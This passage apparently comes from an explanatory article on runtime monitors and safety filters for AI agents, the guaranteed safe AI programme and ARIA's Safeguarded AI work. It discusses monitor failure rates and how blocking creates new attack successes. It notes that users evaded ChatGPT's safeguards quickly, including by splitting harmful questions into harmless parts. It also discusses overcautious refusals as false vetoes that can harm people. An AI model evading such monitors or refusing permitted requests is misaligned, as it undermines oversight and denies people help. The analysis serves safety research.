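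The smaller judge stopped more attacks because it blocked most of what the agent tried to do. The reduction with the larger judge was not statistically significant.

In a separate comparison of 389 matched tasks, the gate with the larger judge prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, but another 22 succeeded only with the gate in place. With the smaller judge, the figures were 34 and 5. Some of these differences may be chance variation between runs. Ray attributes the new attacks to the way blocking changed what the agent did next. A designer who counted only the attacks in the original recordings would have missed the 22 new ones under the larger judge.

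The gate can also use information from its earlier vetoes. In a two-step mathematical model with a permitted risk of 5%, Ray found that a gate with a complete memory of the episode could meet the limit at less than half the cost of one with a fixed threshold. That calculation requires the probability of each response to a block, which nobody knows for a general agent.

### Safety filters for language models

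A judge that only blocks actions doesn't specify what the agent should do instead. Bajcsy and Fisac's *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes extending the safety filters of control engineering to AI systems. Such a filter would monitor the AI at run time and change its intended action as little as possible. The paper presents this extension as an open technical problem.

Pandya and colleagues built such a filter, ReGuard, from a language model with one billion parameters. In their main test, an AI agent steers a simulated car among obstacles using a written description of the scene. ReGuard converts the description into the model's internal representation, called a latent state. Reinforcement learning trains ReGuard to estimate the safety value of each possible action, as in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, but from text instead of exact positions and speeds. If the agent's action has a positive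 value, ReGuard passes it on; otherwise, ReGuard replaces it with the highest-valued action.

The researchers first let each system steer the whole way:

| System | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with access to the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

A small model trained on consequences did much better than large general models from 2025 that received only instructions. On the shopping task, ReGuard stayed within budget from seven of eight starting carts, but GPT-4o did the same without special training.

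ReGuard has no invariance proof. An inductive proof would require that the backup can still recover after any command the monitor passes. ReGuard does not meet this requirement, because its monitor recognised as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which ReGuard's own recovery failed.

The comparison with a conventional guardrail supports the case for recovery, although the guardrail had the lowest failure rate. Pandya and colleagues retrained LlamaGuard, which can only classify actions as safe or unsafe, to detect when the next action would cause a crash. Its failure rate was lowest only because the simulation ended whenever it refused an action, whereas a real car would have kept moving. Adding a recovery controller did not help much, because LlamaGuard checked only the next action and often flagged the danger when a crash was already unavoidable.

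Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that ReGuard needs a simulator that shows which actions end in failure, and that it learns only one fixed rule. Simulators of cars and shopping carts exist, but an agent that negotiates with suppliers would need a simulator of the suppliers.

### When an AI model judges a human's commands

When an AI model refuses a person's request, the human is the primary controller and the model acts as the monitor. The Simplex theorem may seem to apply here, since it holds whatever the human commands.

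Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get into a bank account without the password, and it refuses. An invariance proof would have to show that, from every safe state of the world and for every possible request, the model's response leads to another safe state. But the model has access only to the conversation, so it may be unable to distinguish a thief from an owner who has forgotten the password. After a refusal, the person can still ask someone else or use another program, and the model has no backup controller that takes over the person's actions.

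One could try to prove the narrower claim that the conversation never contains a harmful answer from the model. A refusal adds no such answer, so the induction would work if the model recognised every harmful answer before giving it. But a trained network does the recognising, and nobody has proved how it will respond to every wording of a request. A person can also split a harmful question into parts that look harmless separately. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that testers evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways round its precautions within a day.

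Refusing is not always safe. A paramedic who asks what dose of a drug is lethal may need the answer at once. If the model refuses, it has made a false veto, and a patient may be harmed.

Pandya and colleagues tested a gentler filter, which judges a driver's intended action and gives advice when it expects a failure. The driver was another language model playing a human. Advice raised the share of successful drives from 44.9% to 64.2%. When the simulated driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, successes rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, and 57.1% of drives still failed even though the filter gave advice at 72.4% of steps. These figures overstate how well the filter would do on its own, because the researchers gave it the correct action and it only had to phrase the advice persuasively. The filter also could only advise, so the result depended on whether the driver listened.

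### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues regard these difficulties as a research programme, which they call guaranteed safe AI. They argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in powerful AI systems, because the testers may miss a failure and the system may meet new situations in use. Their alternative has three parts:

- **World model.** A mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
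- **Safety specification.** A mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier.** A program that produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

The world model, the specification and the verification can each be more or less rigorous. A world model may be a learned simulator that nobody understands, a set of causal models that experts have audited, or an abstraction derived from the laws of physics. A specification may be an instruction in ordinary language or a complete formal rule. Verification ranges from informal tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. Dalrymple and colleagues reserve the term "guaranteed safe" for the more rigorous combinations.

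They also plan for the model to be wrong. A monitor would compare the model's predictions with what happens, and a backup system would take over if they differed. The AI could be allowed to act for only a short period at a time. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000.

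### Objections and replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even small AI models are far too large for verification tools. This objection does not defeat the programme, because the verifier can check each output without examining how the AI produced it, much as Black-Box Simplex checks a plan from an untrusted controller.

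Hatfield-Dodds's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a proof about a world model still leaves the problem of showing that the model matches the world, and that the time might be better spent examining the threats directly. Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* adds that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules, and that nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions.

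*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be sound without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is useful if the prediction is always true. The main example is a machine that makes DNA. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to check every protein of the virus against every surface protein of human cells and reject the virus if any pair might let it in, without simulating a whole human body.

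This reply works in principle, but according to the post, the test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which would be false vetoes. The test covers only viruses, so it would pass a gene that makes bacteria resistant to antibiotics. It also needs reliable predictions about proteins, and Hatfield-Dodds considers a formal check of DNA's safety very far beyond present biology.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more general defence. They argue that the most worrying AI systems are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if such systems are possible, accurate world models should be too. But people may not be able to audit an AI's world model, even if it is accurate. An agent can also do damage through ignorance, without an accurate model, as the program that crashed an unknown server did.

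Critics and defenders also disagree about what "guaranteed" means. Dickson takes the programme to promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, who works on ARIA's programme in the field, answers that the specification can itself contain probabilities, so the aim is a quantified risk. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea but says it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That is a fair point against an unconditional guarantee. If the guarantee is conditional, a monitor is still useful for checking whether the conditions hold. However, it may detect an error too late if the action that reveals the error cannot be undone.

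The defenders concede significant limits for open-ended AI. Another commenter on the same post asks how anyone could make a sound model of human psychology. The post says the approach suits well-understood domains, such as electrical grids and supply chains, better than problems that depend on what individual people do. It does not present the approach as a promising way to make chatbots safe.

Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied to Dickson that engineers could design important systems so that specified attacks provably fail, instead of trying to prove that an AI will never attack anything. They would then need a model of their own server, which they can build, rather than a model of everything an AI might do. The proof would protect only the systems that people had rebuilt in this way.

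### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

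The programme has since reduced the scope of its demonstrations and expanded its work on tools. In November 2025 it stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the work. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities. The £18 million set aside for the specialised AI went to an open-source toolkit for writing models, specifications and proofs.

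ARIA then cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, these projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general chat service. That plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA now considers false. Ammann, Dalrymple's successor as director, also writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become "less likely".

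The first applications are now in cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million for work ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, so it is not evidence that modelling the physical world failed. But the programme has moved to a field where engineers can write down exactly how the controlled system works, which is the premise that open-ended agents most clearly lack.

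Some work on physical systems continues. Existing projects will run to completion, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains whose researchers interviewed more than 80 people in the industry. Ammann's plan still lists, as a possible later result, a system made up of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate covering their combined behaviour. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.
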